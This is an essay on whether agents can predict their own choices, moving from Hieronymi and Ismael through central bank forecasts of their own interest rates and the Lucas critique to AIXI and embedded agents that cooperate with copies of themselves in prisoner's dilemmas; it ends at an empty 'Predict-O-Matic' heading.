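White doubts that expected value settles every case of this kind. He imagines a friend who comes into money and says, as if forecasting the weather, that he will probably gamble it away. The forecast may be accurate, but something is wrong with the friend's attitude, because he is speculating about his own conduct when it is up to him to decide.

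White's solution is to limit when a prediction can justify an action. In another of his examples, Pierre knows that he will probably betray a friend's secret eventually, so he tells it now to impress some popular people. White thinks Pierre is wrongly using his own weakness as an opportunity. But White thinks the same prediction could justify telling the secret now if Pierre did so because he would otherwise let it slip when it would do far more harm. This distinction seems sensible, though someone who wants to impress people may easily persuade himself that he is limiting the damage.

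### Two questions instead of two standpoints

Many philosophers explain the difference between predicting and deciding by saying that a person takes two standpoints on herself. She sees herself as an object in nature whose behaviour she might forecast, and also as a free agent who has to choose. The idea comes from Kant, and some of its supporters add that nobody can take both standpoints at once.

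Pamela Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, a draft paper for the Aristotelian Society, argues that the metaphor of two standpoints causes more confusion than it removes, and she replaces it with two questions. A tennis player can ask whether she will lose the match, and answer with evidence, such as how good her opponent is. She can also ask whether to lose it, and answer with reasons for throwing the match, such as saving her strength. Either answer gives her a view of her future in which she loses, but neither question can replace the other.

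To show this, Hieronymi imagines neuroscientists who control a volunteer's thoughts with a chip in her brain. They tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them, but her belief doesn't make her get up. For her to walk intentionally, the scientists have to make her decide to walk, and she will decide because of something that counts in favour of walking, such as wanting fresh air.

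Predictions and decisions are different, but Hieronymi denies that they have to be kept separate. The tennis player might throw the match because she predicts she would lose anyway. People can also be certain of a choice they have yet to make. Someone may be certain that she will marry her partner, but it would be absurd for her to conclude that she had nothing to decide.

Hieronymi explains this by distinguishing certainty about an outcome from the belief that one's decisions can't affect it. A person with a genetic condition may have a 30 per cent chance of a terminal illness whatever she does, so deciding not to fall ill would be pointless even though the outcome is uncertain. The marriage, by contrast, is certain only because the woman is certain to decide to marry.

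Her opponents could reply that this certainty comes from a decision the person has already made. Hieronymi therefore describes someone who is thinking about adopting a child and whose best friend is confident that she will. She trusts her friend and so believes it too, but she hasn't decided, because she doesn't yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to. As she comes to see them that way, her trust in the prediction should grow, and she doesn't have to forget the prediction to make up her mind.

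This is a good counterexample to the weak thesis, at least if the woman is completely certain. A defender might say that she must have some doubt, or she would have nothing to think about. But her friend predicts that she will think about it and then decide to adopt. If she stopped thinking because she already knew the answer, she would remove one of the steps that made the prediction reliable.

In the cases philosophers usually discuss, the prediction and the decision conflict. Professor Procrastinate believes that he should accept an invitation to write a review and finish it on time, but predicts that he won't finish. Hieronymi attributes the problem to this conflict, not to self-prediction itself. Procrastinate could make a side bet that gives him a stronger motive to finish, which would change the prediction. If that wouldn't work, he should decline the invitation. He would be in bad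 faith, in Jean-Paul Sartre's sense, if he pretended that the prediction had settled the matter and left him no decision to make.

### Ismael's open future

The woman who trusts her friend's prediction goes on to fulfil it, but she could have reacted against it. Ismael describes someone who worries all night over a big decision and settles on the cautious option. When her partner says he knew she would, she angrily does the opposite. Until the last moment, an agent can use any prediction about herself as a reason to do something else. Ismael concludes that an agent's future is open for her even in a deterministic world, and that this openness is more than ignorance, because what she is trying to know depends on what she thinks about it.

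Ismael develops the argument with a chess program that plays White and tries to calculate how its game will go. The program could calculate a game between two other deterministic programs, even if one were an exact copy of itself. In its own game it gets stuck at the first move, which depends on a decision it hasn't made. For any legal move, "I decide to make this move" comes true if the program decides on it, so several answers are consistent, and Ismael says that the prediction becomes a decision. White's third move depends on Black's second, which depends on White's first, so White has to decide, wait and decide again.

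Both players see the whole board, but they should assign different probabilities to the same future moves. Black predicts White's next move from White's past play, but chooses its own reply by deliberating. The physicist Carlo Rovelli, whose comments Ismael builds on, holds that the openness is irreducible because knowledge is part of the world and affects events in it.

In the chess example, a deterministic program will make one particular move in a given position, and an engineer can find out which by running a copy. Several answers look consistent only because the calculation leaves out how the program chooses. The program could include this by running its own code, but then it would be choosing its move.

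Ismael accepts that a bystander who doesn't interfere can predict the move. The openness she describes is therefore relative to the one choosing, and doesn't mean that the same program could make different moves from the same state. It also applies most clearly at the moment of choice. At breakfast, the woman with the job offer can say that she will decide tonight to accept it, and turn out to be wrong.

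### Objections and replies

Price objects that being part of the world one predicts isn't enough to make the future feel open. He extends his example of angels that only observe. Suppose each angel sits on a Berliner's shoulder and tries to predict what she will do, but its predictions unsettle her and change her behaviour in ways it can't foresee. The angel still has no preferences and makes no choices. Price then imagines a mind related to its own body as the angel is to the Berliner, and compares its condition to severe depression. Such a mind would gather information about itself but never use it to act, and it would have no sense of controlling the future.

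Price also thinks Ismael hasn't explained why people can't affect the past. The evidential links between an action and other events run in both directions in time. In his view, the links with the past break because people deliberate before they act, so their own orientation in time has to be part of the explanation.

In replies that appeared online in 2025, Ismael agrees with Price that deliberation takes more than self-reference. She calls anything that does something an agent in a thin sense, even a rock, and then adds in stages the abilities that deliberation needs. She and Price disagree mainly about what comes first. Price starts from the agent's direction in time, while Ismael explains that direction by the physical conditions under which creatures that use information evolved. Price seems right about self-reference, and this matters for Ismael's conclusion because interference can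 make a prediction unreliable for an angel too, but only something that chooses can turn a prediction into a decision.

Zijian Zhu objects that Ismael moves without justification from unstable beliefs to unstable facts. He asks why a person can't hold contrary views at different times about the same fixed fact. Ismael answers by contrasting a detective with a patient. The detective suspects the husband one day and the butler the next, but who committed the crime doesn't depend on her suspicions. The patient wavers between lifelong medicine and a risky operation, and whether he has the operation depends on what he finally decides.

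The comparison shows that the two facts differ, but it doesn't fully answer Zhu. Where a rolling ball stops depends on its bounces, yet in a deterministic world its stopping place is settled before it bounces. The patient's decision could likewise depend on his wavering and still be settled before he wavers. Ismael says elsewhere in her replies that the objective facts are the objective facts, and that she isn't claiming that the universe undergoes an absolute process of coming into being. Given those concessions, the patient's future is open only in the sense that it depends on a decision he hasn't made yet.

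Zhu also worries that if changing beliefs made facts unstable, the past would be unstable too, because people lose old records and discover new ones. Ismael replies that a record in her sense is any physical trace that some possible measurement could detect, even if no one has the instrument to make it. Such traces make past events independent of what anyone does now, so we can reasonably treat gaps in our knowledge of the past as ordinary ignorance.

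Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2024), in *On Explaining Temporally Asymmetric Experiences*, doubt that prediction has to be impossible in principle to explain why the future seems open. People have never been able to gather and process enough information to predict their lives in detail. If unpredictability explains the feeling, this practical limit is already enough, and the further fact that perfect prediction is impossible in principle adds little.

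Braddon-Mitchell and Miller also describe Pippa, who works in Michigan and is considering a job in Hong Kong. She gathers information about both jobs and deliberates. During a tea break, she thinks that she will almost certainly stay in Michigan, given what she knows about her own psychology. She then goes back to deliberating and eventually decides to stay. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller suggest that one process in her mind was deliberating while another predicted the result, and that the prediction was possible because it didn't affect the deliberation. On their account, Pippa's forecast was prediction-independent even though she was both forecaster and subject.

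Ismael grants that such predictions are possible. Her husband can predict what she will order in a restaurant, and she can often predict it herself. She insists only that she could act on the prediction if she chose to, so whether it is right depends on what she does. This is much weaker than claiming that she can't predict her choice. Pippa might rebel against her tea-break thought, but if people like her rarely do, she can allow for the chance that she will and still be almost certain of her prediction.

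### Whether she will, and whether to

Predicting one's own choice is logically impossible only for someone who, like the box with two lights, is sure to act against whatever she predicts about herself. Most people choosing a drink or a job don't do this, and can put a probability on what they will do without contradicting themselves. Getting that probability right is often hard in practice, because they may be tired, torn or short of information about themselves.

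Hieronymi's two questions account for most of what remains. The farmer might judge from her record that she is 80 per cent likely to irrigate this summer. She can use that figure now to decide how much diesel to order for the pump. But she couldn't use it to decide whether to irrigate, even if it were 99 per cent. She needs two conditional forecasts for that, one of the harvest with the extra water and one without it.

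## Forecasts by institutions that also set policy

A central bank sets a short-term interest rate. A higher rate discourages borrowing and spending, which brings inflation down, usually over a year or two. To forecast next year's inflation, the bank's economists must therefore assume something about what the bank itself will do.

Unlike the farmer, the bank also has a reason to publish its forecast. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, notes that central banks use forecasts both to help choose policy and to manage what markets expect. Announcing a forecast doesn't change how a crop grows, but lenders and employers may change their plans when they hear a central bank's forecast.

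### What the bank assumes about its own rate

Suppose next year's inflation will be

inflation = *u* − 0.5*r*

where *r* is the number of percentage points by which the bank raises its rate, and *u* is what inflation would be without a rise. The bank aims for 2 per cent inflation, and its economists estimate that *u* is 5. Financial markets expect a rise of 4 points, but the bank intends a rise of 6. It could publish any of three forecasts.

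| Assumption about the bank's rate | Rise | Inflation forecast |
|---|---|---|
| It stays constant | 0 | 5% |
| It follows the path markets expect | 4 | 3% |
| It follows the bank's own intended path | 6 | 2% |

All three come from the same model, but only the last describes what the bank expects to happen. The other two are conditional forecasts, and the bank intends to prevent their condition from being met.

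Until 2004, the Bank of England's main forecast assumed that the Bank's interest rate would stay constant, so its policymakers did not have to agree on their plans or reveal them. But the forecast also used exchange rates and long-term interest rates, which reflected investors' belief that the Bank's rate would change, so its assumptions conflicted. The Bank then switched to assuming the interest rate path that markets expected, and the European Central Bank did the same in 2006.

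The bank can hint at its plans by publishing a forecast based on the market path. In the example, investors who see a forecast of 3 per cent from a bank that aims for 2 can infer that it thinks a rise of 4 points is too small. Once they expect a rise of 6, the forecast based on their expectations is 2 per cent, which matches the bank's target. This forecast is a fixed point, like an election forecast that comes true after voters react to it.

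New Zealand's central bank began publishing its own intended path for interest rates in 1997, followed by Norway's in 2005 and Sweden's in 2007. This is the most informative method, but people may mistake the path for a promise. In February 2022 Sweden's Riksbank published a path that put its first rate rise in the second half of 2024, but it raised the rate in April 2022.

### The Bernanke review

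British inflation reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices. The Bank of England had at first expected the surge to be temporary. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review* suggests that the Bank probably relied too much on "anchored expectations", the assumption that people would keep believing inflation would return to its target. City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform* recounts that the Bank then had to raise rates further and faster than it had signalled.

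In 2023 the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. Bernanke made 12 recommendations about the Bank's data and models, its use of forecasts in decisions, and its communication with the public (Bank of England, 2024). The Bank committed to acting on all of them.

One problem was that the forecast did not clearly represent anyone's view. Central Banking's *What is forecasting for* describes it as a mixture, possibly believed by nobody, of staff projections and the views of the rate-setting committee. The forecast also assumed that interest rates would follow the path markets expected, even though the committee might not intend to set them that way. Bernanke recommended that the Bank give this central forecast less prominence, drop the fan charts showing its uncertainty, and publish alternative scenarios. He did not recommend that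 the committee publish its own rate path, and left that question for later.

A scenario is a forecast of what both the economy and the bank would do if some condition held. In the example, the bank could announce that it would raise its rate by 2 points if *u* turned out to be 3, by 4 if it were 4 and by 6 if it were 5. The public would then learn how the bank reacts to news, as well as what it currently expects. In May 2025 the Bank of England published two scenarios alongside its main forecast, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation.

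In *The Bernanke Review*, a collection introduced by Aikman and Barwell, Tomasz Wieladek of the investment firm T. Rowe Price warned that moving to guidance based on scenarios might raise British risk premia, the extra return that investors demand for bearing uncertainty. Several possible paths could leave investors less sure where interest rates are going. But if rates were already that uncertain, publishing a single path would only have hidden the uncertainty.

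### When good policy hides its own effect

The bank needs to know the 0.5 in the formula to produce any of these forecasts. It can't easily learn this from its own past, especially if it has done its job well.

The table compares a bank that knows the effect of its rate with a bank that thinks the effect is twice as strong as it is. Both aim for 2 per cent and estimate *u* correctly.

| Inflation without a rise (*u*) | Rise by the first bank | Resulting inflation | Rise by the second bank | Resulting inflation |
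|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2 | 2% | 1 | 2.5% |
| 4% | 4 | 2% | 2 | 3% |
| 5% | 6 | 2% | 3 | 3.5% |

At both banks, each percentage point added to the interest rate lowers inflation by half a point. But at the first bank, inflation is 2 per cent however much the rate rises, so the rate and inflation appear unrelated. At the second, larger rises go with higher inflation, and a careless reader might conclude that raising rates causes inflation.

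Comparing patients of equal severity corrects for the doctor's giving her drug mostly to mild cases. A similar comparison isn't possible for the first bank, because it raised its rate by 4 points every time *u* was 4, so no similar years had a different rate.

This could do damage if a new governor came to believe that interest rates don't matter and that inflation is naturally 2 per cent. His theory would fit the first bank's history perfectly, but if he stopped raising the rate, inflation would be 3, 4 or 5 per cent.

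Mistakes by the bank would provide better evidence of the rate's effect on inflation. Suppose the committee sometimes sets the rate one point too high or too low for reasons unconnected with the economy, such as a member missing a meeting. When *u* is 3, the bank then raises the rate by either 1 point or 3, and inflation is 2.5 or 1.5 per cent respectively. The two extra points lower inflation by one point, which is the true effect.

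### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that the statistical relations economists use to advise governments depend partly on what people expect governments to do. This argument is now called the *Lucas critique*. If a new policy changes those expectations, even an accurately estimated relation may no longer hold.

Sims (1982), in *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models*, discusses an example by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott about inflation and unemployment. With invented numbers, it goes like this:

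unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

As long as people expect zero inflation, each extra percentage point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. An economist who sees only this pattern may advise the government to accept 4 per cent inflation to reduce unemployment from 6 to 4 per cent. This works at first, but once people expect 4 per cent inflation, unemployment returns to 6 per cent while inflation stays at 4 per cent. If the economist attributes this rise in unemployment to an unrelated cause, he may recommend still more inflation.

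Lucas and Thomas Sargent proposed to estimate what a change of policy would not affect, such as people's aims and the technology available to them, and to use these estimates to predict how people would behave under each possible policy rule. They relied on *rational expectations*, the assumption that people forecast as well as the economist's model does. In *An Interview with Thomas J. Sargent* (Evans and Honkapohja, 2005), Sargent calls this a "communism of models", because the people in the model, the economist and God all share the same model.

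Sims accepted the warning but called it a "cautionary footnote" to ordinary policy analysis. He thought Kydland and Prescott had shown only that a wrong model leads to bad advice. Economists who kept checking their model as inflation rose would soon notice that unemployment depended on the gap between current inflation and its recent average. They could then give fairly good advice without knowing how people form expectations. Similarly, someone who has seen many past taxes on peanuts can predict the effect of another one without separately measuring supply and demand.

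Sims considered the critique a special case of the general rule that statistical models become unreliable far outside the conditions that produced their data. It added to that rule because a policy can be unusual in its timing as well as its size. If quarterly changes in the money supply have usually been about 3 per cent in either direction, a single rise of 3 per cent is ordinary, but twelve in a row would be unprecedented and would probably change what people expect.

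This seems right about most interest-rate decisions, which resemble earlier ones. It is less helpful when a government adopts an inflation target for the first time. Sims agreed that history is a poor guide to the long-run effects of a lasting change of rule, but he thought such changes were rare. He later recalled in *Monetary Policy Models* that many economists had drawn the opposite lesson from Lucas and stopped studying month-to-month decisions, as if only the choice of a permanent rule mattered.

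### If the policymaker is part of the model

Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon pointed out in the early 1980s that Lucas and Sargent's method also had an inconsistency. Grossman (1984), in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, explains the inconsistency with a story about engineering students, who can delay their studies if they expect the cost to fall.

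Suppose that raising this year's cost by £1,000 deters 10 of every 100 students from starting this year, while raising the cost they expect next year by £1,000 persuades 6 to start now. The number starting this year then falls by 10 if students expect a £1,000 rise to last one year, by 4 if they expect it to be permanent, and by 7 if they expect half of it to last.

An economist using Lucas and Sargent's method would estimate how students behave under a rule they believe is permanent, and then calculate the effect of a different permanent rule, which gives the 4. But if he uses the 4 to advise a minister who is about to change the rule, he is assuming that students believed the old rule was permanent and will believe the same of the new one. Students who have seen ministers replaced would probably believe neither. Grossman says that the method instead estimates how many students there would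 have been if the cost had always been higher.

The economist can fix this by modelling how and why ministers change the rules. But the model then already includes the decision he is advising on. If it assumes the minister always picks the best option, it is unclear what advice could add. If he instead treats the minister's decision as free, he misdescribes how past ministers made their decisions and how the students expected them to decide.

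Sargent and Neil Wallace had seen this problem in 1976. Grossman quotes their worry that a fully consistent model would leave no room for advice by "ruling out freedom for the policymaker". According to Grossman, Sargent admitted the contradiction in *Autoregressions, expectations, and advice* (1984) but still defended the simpler method because he wanted economists to be able to recommend policies. Grossman replied that wanting to give advice doesn't justify using an inconsistent model.

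Sargent and Wallace's worry resembles Levi's claim that a person can't predict a choice while making it. Both seem mistaken, because a minister who knows how likely she is to raise fees still has to decide whether to raise them.

Sims avoided the dilemma by denying that policymakers usually choose permanent rules. He imagined two political camps that prefer different sizes of money supply. Policy falls between their preferences and shifts as their relative strength changes. Each politician may have clear reasons, but the public can't fully predict who will win, so policy looks partly random from outside. Over enough years, these shifts give an adviser a range of policies and outcomes to learn from. She can then predict the effects of the options being considered without assuming that the winner's choice has no causes.

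The weak point is that a choice can be unpredictable to the public and still depend on the economy. If only the first bank could observe *u*, its rate rises would surprise everyone else but still provide no information about their effect.

Sims used American data from 1948 to 1981 to measure how much of the error in forecasting output six quarters ahead came from surprise changes in the money supply. The share was 41 per cent in a model containing only money, prices and output, which suggested that money had a powerful effect. It fell to 15 per cent when he added an interest rate and the federal government's spending and revenue. He also showed that money could appear to drive the economy even if the central bank was only supplying what people demanded. For example, people who expect higher incomes may want more cash before their incomes rise.

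### The adviser and the spectator

Grossman accepted the full model, which includes the policymaker, and argued that advice can still be useful. He imagined a government that wants a certain number of engineers and sets the cost of studying to reach that number. If the government understands students well enough, the number who graduate will equal its target, plus or minus some random error. A forecaster who knows the target can then predict the number of graduates without knowing the cost or how students respond to it.

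An outsider who knows that a competent central bank aims for 2 per cent inflation can predict 2 per cent without knowing anything about interest rates. The bank's own economists can't rely on this reasoning. If they assumed inflation would be 2 per cent anyway and left the interest rate alone, they would make the outsider's forecast wrong.

Grossman distinguished the policy adviser, who is "part of the action", from the economist who studies policy and is "part of the audience". The economist's forecast may be accurate only because the adviser did her own calculations.

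This is a good answer to the claim that a predictable policymaker has no use for advice. But Grossman's government already knows exactly how students respond, so his model leaves out one of the main reasons for hiring an adviser. The second bank, which overestimates the effect of its rate, would benefit from an adviser. A spectator would also have to know about the bank's mistake to predict that inflation will exceed 2 per cent.

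### A conditional forecast at work

Sims used his model to check the Reagan administration's economic forecast for 1982 and 1983. He first ran the model without constraints, then with the money supply, interest rates and federal budget set to follow the administration's projections.

| | Output growth, 1982 | Output growth, 1983 | Inflation, 1982 | Inflation, 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administration's forecast | 3.0% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
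| Model, forecasting freely | 2.8% | 4.1% | 8.7% | 8.2% |
| Model, given the administration's policies | −1.0% | 0.4% | 6.7% | 5.7% |

The administration's inflation forecast was close to what the model predicted under those policies, but its growth forecast was far more optimistic. It helps to state which policies a forecast assumes, because similar growth forecasts can rest on different policies. For 1982, the model's unconditional forecast had nearly the same growth as the administration's, but much looser policy.

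Output did fall in 1982, then grew strongly in 1983. But this isn't a fair test of the conditional forecast, because the money supply grew about twice as fast as the administration had projected.

This exercise also differs from forecasting what a policy would cause. Sims's model found the most likely outcome if money and interest rates followed the given paths, whatever had moved them. In Pearl's terms, that is closer to observing a variable than to intervening on it. Sims acknowledged that the data alone couldn't show which movements were due to policy, so interpreting the results required judgement.

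### When the forecast is part of the policy

Sims treated an announcement about future policy as one kind of policy action, so a model can include the announcement's effects along with those of the interest rate. For example, suppose a two-year loan costs the average of the bank's rate this year and the rate lenders expect next year. If the rate is 3 per cent and lenders expect it to stay there, the loan costs 3 per cent. If the bank then announces that it will raise the rate to 5 per cent next year, and lenders believe it, the loan costs 4 per cent today, before the bank has changed its rate.

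A published rate path is therefore both a prediction of the bank's own behaviour and an attempt to influence everyone else's. These aims can conflict. If announcing a rate rise for next year slows borrowing enough to bring inflation down, the bank may no longer want to raise the rate when the time comes. Kydland and Prescott called this *time inconsistency*. Sims thought it might explain why governments had often departed from their announced plans and why the public had learned to doubt them.

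A bank can allow for this by forecasting how much people will believe it. If lenders expect only half of the announced rise, next year's expected rate is 4 per cent and the loan costs 3.5 per cent. But if the bank often announces rises it doesn't carry out, lenders will believe it less and its estimate of their reaction will go out of date, as Lucas warned.

A bank can depart from its path in good faith. The Riksbank had good reason to abandon its path in 2022, when inflation turned out much higher than it had expected. Outsiders can judge such cases more easily if the bank has also published what it would do in other circumstances. If it said it would raise its rate by 2 points when *u* was 3 and by 6 when *u* was 5, then a rise of 6 points in a year when *u* is 5 follows its plan, even if its main forecast was a rise of 2.

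## Artificial agents modelled as part of their environment

*AIXI*, the best-known theory of an ideal learning machine, is a mathematical definition of an agent that could learn to do well in a very wide range of environments. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000. No computer could run it, but researchers use it to study what perfect prediction and planning would look like. The theory leaves the agent out of the environment it predicts, unlike a central bank that publishes its intended rate path and has to include itself in its own forecast.

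### AIXI

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, explain how AIXI works before they change it. AIXI takes an action *a*, receives a percept *e*, and repeats. The percept includes an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Each of AIXI's hypotheses, ν, is a program that gives the probability of every percept after every history and action. Before AIXI has seen anything, a hypothesis has the weight

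*w*(ν) = 2⁻ᴷ

where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of ν. A 10-bit hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit one with about one in a million, so AIXI favours simple explanations.

Let *h* be the history so far, and let ξ be the weighted average of all the hypotheses. After each percept, AIXI multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by

ν(*e* | *h*, *a*) / ξ(*e* | *h*, *a*)

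AIXI shifts weight toward the hypotheses that gave the percept a high probability. It then follows the plan with the highest expected reward, discounting later rewards.

The action *a* appears only to the right of the bar, so it is treated as given. AIXI assigns no probability to its own action, and choosing an action doesn't change any of the weights. This makes the choice exogenous, much as in Pearl's circuit, which has no equation for the experimenter's decision. However, AIXI isn't causally isolated, since its actions can change everything around it.

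### An environment that contains another AIXI

AIXI's predictions become accurate, even in an environment that keeps changing, if the true environment is among its hypotheses. Economists call this condition a *grain of truth*. AIXI's total expected error over its whole life, measured in bits, is at most log₂(1/*w*), where *w* is the starting weight it gives the true environment. For example, a weight of 1/1,024 limits the error to 10 bits.

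When two AIXI agents share a world, each is part of the other's environment. AIXI's hypotheses include only environments whose probabilities a program could approximate from below, and AIXI's own behaviour is too hard to compute to meet that condition. The true environment is therefore missing from both agents' hypotheses, and the guarantee of accurate predictions no longer applies.

Adding the missing hypothesis doesn't solve the problem. If agent A adds B's strategy to its list, A's predictions change, and A may act differently. A's new strategy may then be missing from B's list. Adding it there may change what B does, and so on. The economist who kept correcting his wheat forecast had the same problem, and the solution is again a fixed point, in this case a list of hypotheses that already contains the best strategies for agents who use that list. Researchers found such lists in 2015 and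 2016, but for agents that still left themselves out of their models.

### A universe with the agent in it

Meulemans and colleagues replace environments with *universes*. A universe, λ, gives the probability of the agent's own actions as well as its percepts. The agent averages all the universes it considers into a mixture, ρ, which has two parts. The self-model, ρ(*a* | *h*), predicts the agent's next action, and the environment model, ρ(*e* | *h*, *a*), predicts the percept that follows.

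The agent updates its weights after each percept, as AIXI does, but also after each of its own actions:

*w*(λ | *h*, *a*) = *w*(λ | *h*) × λ(*a* | *h*) / ρ(*a* | *h*)

The agent's action is evidence about which universe it is in. To choose an action, the agent uses this evidence to calculate what it should expect to perceive after each possible action, then picks the best plan. ρ must give every possible action a probability above zero, because otherwise the agent would divide by zero when considering an action it was certain not to take. This requirement is close to the weak thesis that someone who is still choosing is never certain what she will choose.

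Predicting its own actions isn't enough to make an agent behave differently from AIXI. An earlier design, Self-AIXI, also predicts its own actions, but it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. Let π be the agent's strategy and ν the rest of the universe. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if *w*(λ) always equals *w*(π) × *w*(ν), an agent of their kind acts just like one that leaves itself out. They measure departures from this rule by

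*S* = log [*w*(λ) / (*w*(π) × *w*(ν))]

When *S* is above zero, the strategy and the environment occur together more often than by chance, for example because the environment contains a copy of the agent.

### A dilemma between copies

In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

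An agent that treats the other's move as independent of its own always defects. If the other cooperates with probability *c*, cooperating is worth 3*c* on average and defecting is worth 1 + 4*c*, so defecting is better by 1 + *c*, whatever *c* is.

Now suppose an agent thinks the other is 80 per cent likely to be an exact copy of itself, and 20 per cent likely to be a stranger who cooperates half the time. It also gives itself an even chance of cooperating. These are its weights for the four possible outcomes:

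| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 45% | 5% |
| Agent defects | 5% | 45% |

If the agent cooperates, only the top row remains, and the chance that the other also cooperates is 45/50, or 90 per cent. The expected score from cooperating is therefore 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points. If the agent defects, there is a 90 per cent chance that both defect and a 10 per cent chance that it defects alone, so its expected score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 points. The agent therefore cooperates, and would do so whenever it put the chance of a matching move above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

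Neither move affects the other in any of the four outcomes. The two moves are linked only because the agent doesn't know which outcome it is in, and its own move is evidence about which one it is.

Meulemans and colleagues also show how copies of an agent could learn to cooperate without knowing that they are copies. In each round of their repeated game, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agents care only about the current round. Both start by defecting, and their moves always match because they run the same program. With each match, they assign a higher probability to the other being a copy, and they start to cooperate once they consider a copy more likely than a stranger.

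Suppose each agent starts with a 10 per cent belief that the other is a copy, and a stranger would defect half the time in the early rounds. After three matching defections, the probability of a copy is 47 per cent. After four it is 64 per cent, so both cooperate from the fifth round on. But if the agents think that strangers who always defect are common enough, no run of defections will convince them that they are facing a copy, and they will defect for ever.

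### Evidence and influence

Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent chooses actions by what they are evidence for. Supporters of the rival *causal decision theory* object that this confuses evidence with influence. An agent's cooperation may be evidence that the other agent is cooperating, but it does not cause the other agent to cooperate, just as wetting the grass does not make it rain.

The causal version of the agent would update its weights on percepts but not on its own actions. Its estimated probability that the other agent will cooperate would then stay at 50 per cent whatever it does, so the same starting beliefs would lead to the opposite choice.

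| | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Own move counts as evidence | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Own move set from outside | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Meulemans and colleagues reply that setting a variable from outside a system makes sense only for an agent that is outside it. They accept causal decision theory for an agent that is separate from what it models. But an embedded agent's deliberation is one of the events in its universe, and nothing outside the universe sets its action. An agent that assumes otherwise, they argue, discards evidence and makes worse predictions. In the example, the causal agent expects 3 points from defecting, but if its beliefs about copies are right, it will get 1.4 on average.

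This is a good reply about prediction, but it doesn't settle how an agent should choose. A causal decision theorist can agree that defectors will average 1.4 points and cooperators 2.7, and still recommend defecting, because defecting earns more whatever the other agent does.

Being part of the world does not give an agent reason to act on every correlation. Price's link between doughnuts and a Berlin childhood disappears as soon as someone acts on it. Exact copies are different because they respond to reasons in the same way, so their moves remain correlated even when both think about the correlation. The 90 per cent case is less secure. If the agent had estimated that figure from how similar agents played in the past, it might no longer hold once one of them began to reason in a new way.

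Cooperating with a copy doesn't prove that an agent models itself, either. In a more general setting, Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent that leaves itself out of its model but suspects that its environment copies its moves. Two such agents can also learn to cooperate. Each acts as if its move causes the other's. This is false, but nothing in the game contradicts it.

### Why expect a copy

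The agent's 80 per cent belief in a copy can come from its prior. Meulemans and colleagues use the same kind of prior as AIXI, but apply it to whole universes. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000, while describing two copies takes 1,000 plus a short instruction to repeat. Because the prior favours shorter descriptions, it gives far more weight to the universe with copies.

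They prove that under this prior, beliefs about the agent and beliefs about its environment are always linked, whichever programming language one uses to measure length. The proof uses specially constructed pairs of strategies and environments to show that *S* can be as large as one likes, and a second theorem extends the result to many strategies and environments that share parts of their programs. This shows that an ideal reasoner shouldn't treat itself as unrelated to everything else, but not that the link is strong enough to make cooperation the better choice in any particular game.

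### Mutual prediction without an endless regress

Two agents that predict each other seem to need endless calculations, since A must predict B's prediction of A's prediction, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this with an *oracle*, an imagined device that programs can consult for answers no computer could work out.

Earlier work on *reflective oracles* shows how an oracle can answer questions about programs that consult it. For example, a program might query the oracle on whether the program's chance of printing 1 is greater than ½, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always gives the same answer, that answer is wrong. But if it answers by tossing a fair coin, the chance of a 1 is exactly ½, and the oracle's rules allow either answer when the chance equals the number in the question.

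This is the same problem as the box with two lights, except that ½ is now a possible solution. The oracle gives the correct probability but can't predict which digit the program will print, so Wolpert's theorem still holds.

The oracle in the 2025 paper answers questions about the mixture ρ, such as whether the probability of a certain next digit is above ¾. Since ρ is an average over programs that can consult the oracle, the oracle's answers depend on programs whose behaviour depends on those answers. The main existence theorem proves that a consistent set of answers exists. An agent can then estimate any probability by asking questions that narrow it down, and ten are usually enough to find it to within about one part in a thousand. The agent never has to simulate another agent simulating it, because the oracle's answers already take that into account.

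### How much rests on the oracle

If the true universe, including the agent, has some weight in the mixture, the agent's predictions of its percepts and its own actions converge to the truth. In repeated games where everyone knows the payoffs and sees every move, Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents also approach what they call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs.

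That guarantee is weak outside such games. The same paper proves that in a general environment, any set of strategies without randomness is an equilibrium of this kind, given suitable beliefs. For example, a robot might wrongly believe that leaving its usual route would lead to disaster, and never find out because it never leaves. Treating actions as evidence can make this worse, because the robot may take leaving the route as a sign that it lives in a dangerous universe.

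The agents are also impossible to build, because no computer could calculate their predictions exactly. A practical approximation would probably not include the true universe among its hypotheses, and nobody knows how well the results would hold in that case.

The most important idealisation is that all the agents consult the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the agents a "precomputed consistency". With their new oracle, the agents must also share a prior, and they can ask only a limited number of questions for each digit they produce. Reflective oracles remove both restrictions, but they assign arbitrary outputs to programs that get stuck. In either case, the agents get the solution to predicting one another from the oracle, which no program in their universe could replace, rather than working it out themselves. An election forecaster who solves *f*(*p*) =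 *p*, by contrast, has to know how voters react.

### Predict-O-Matic

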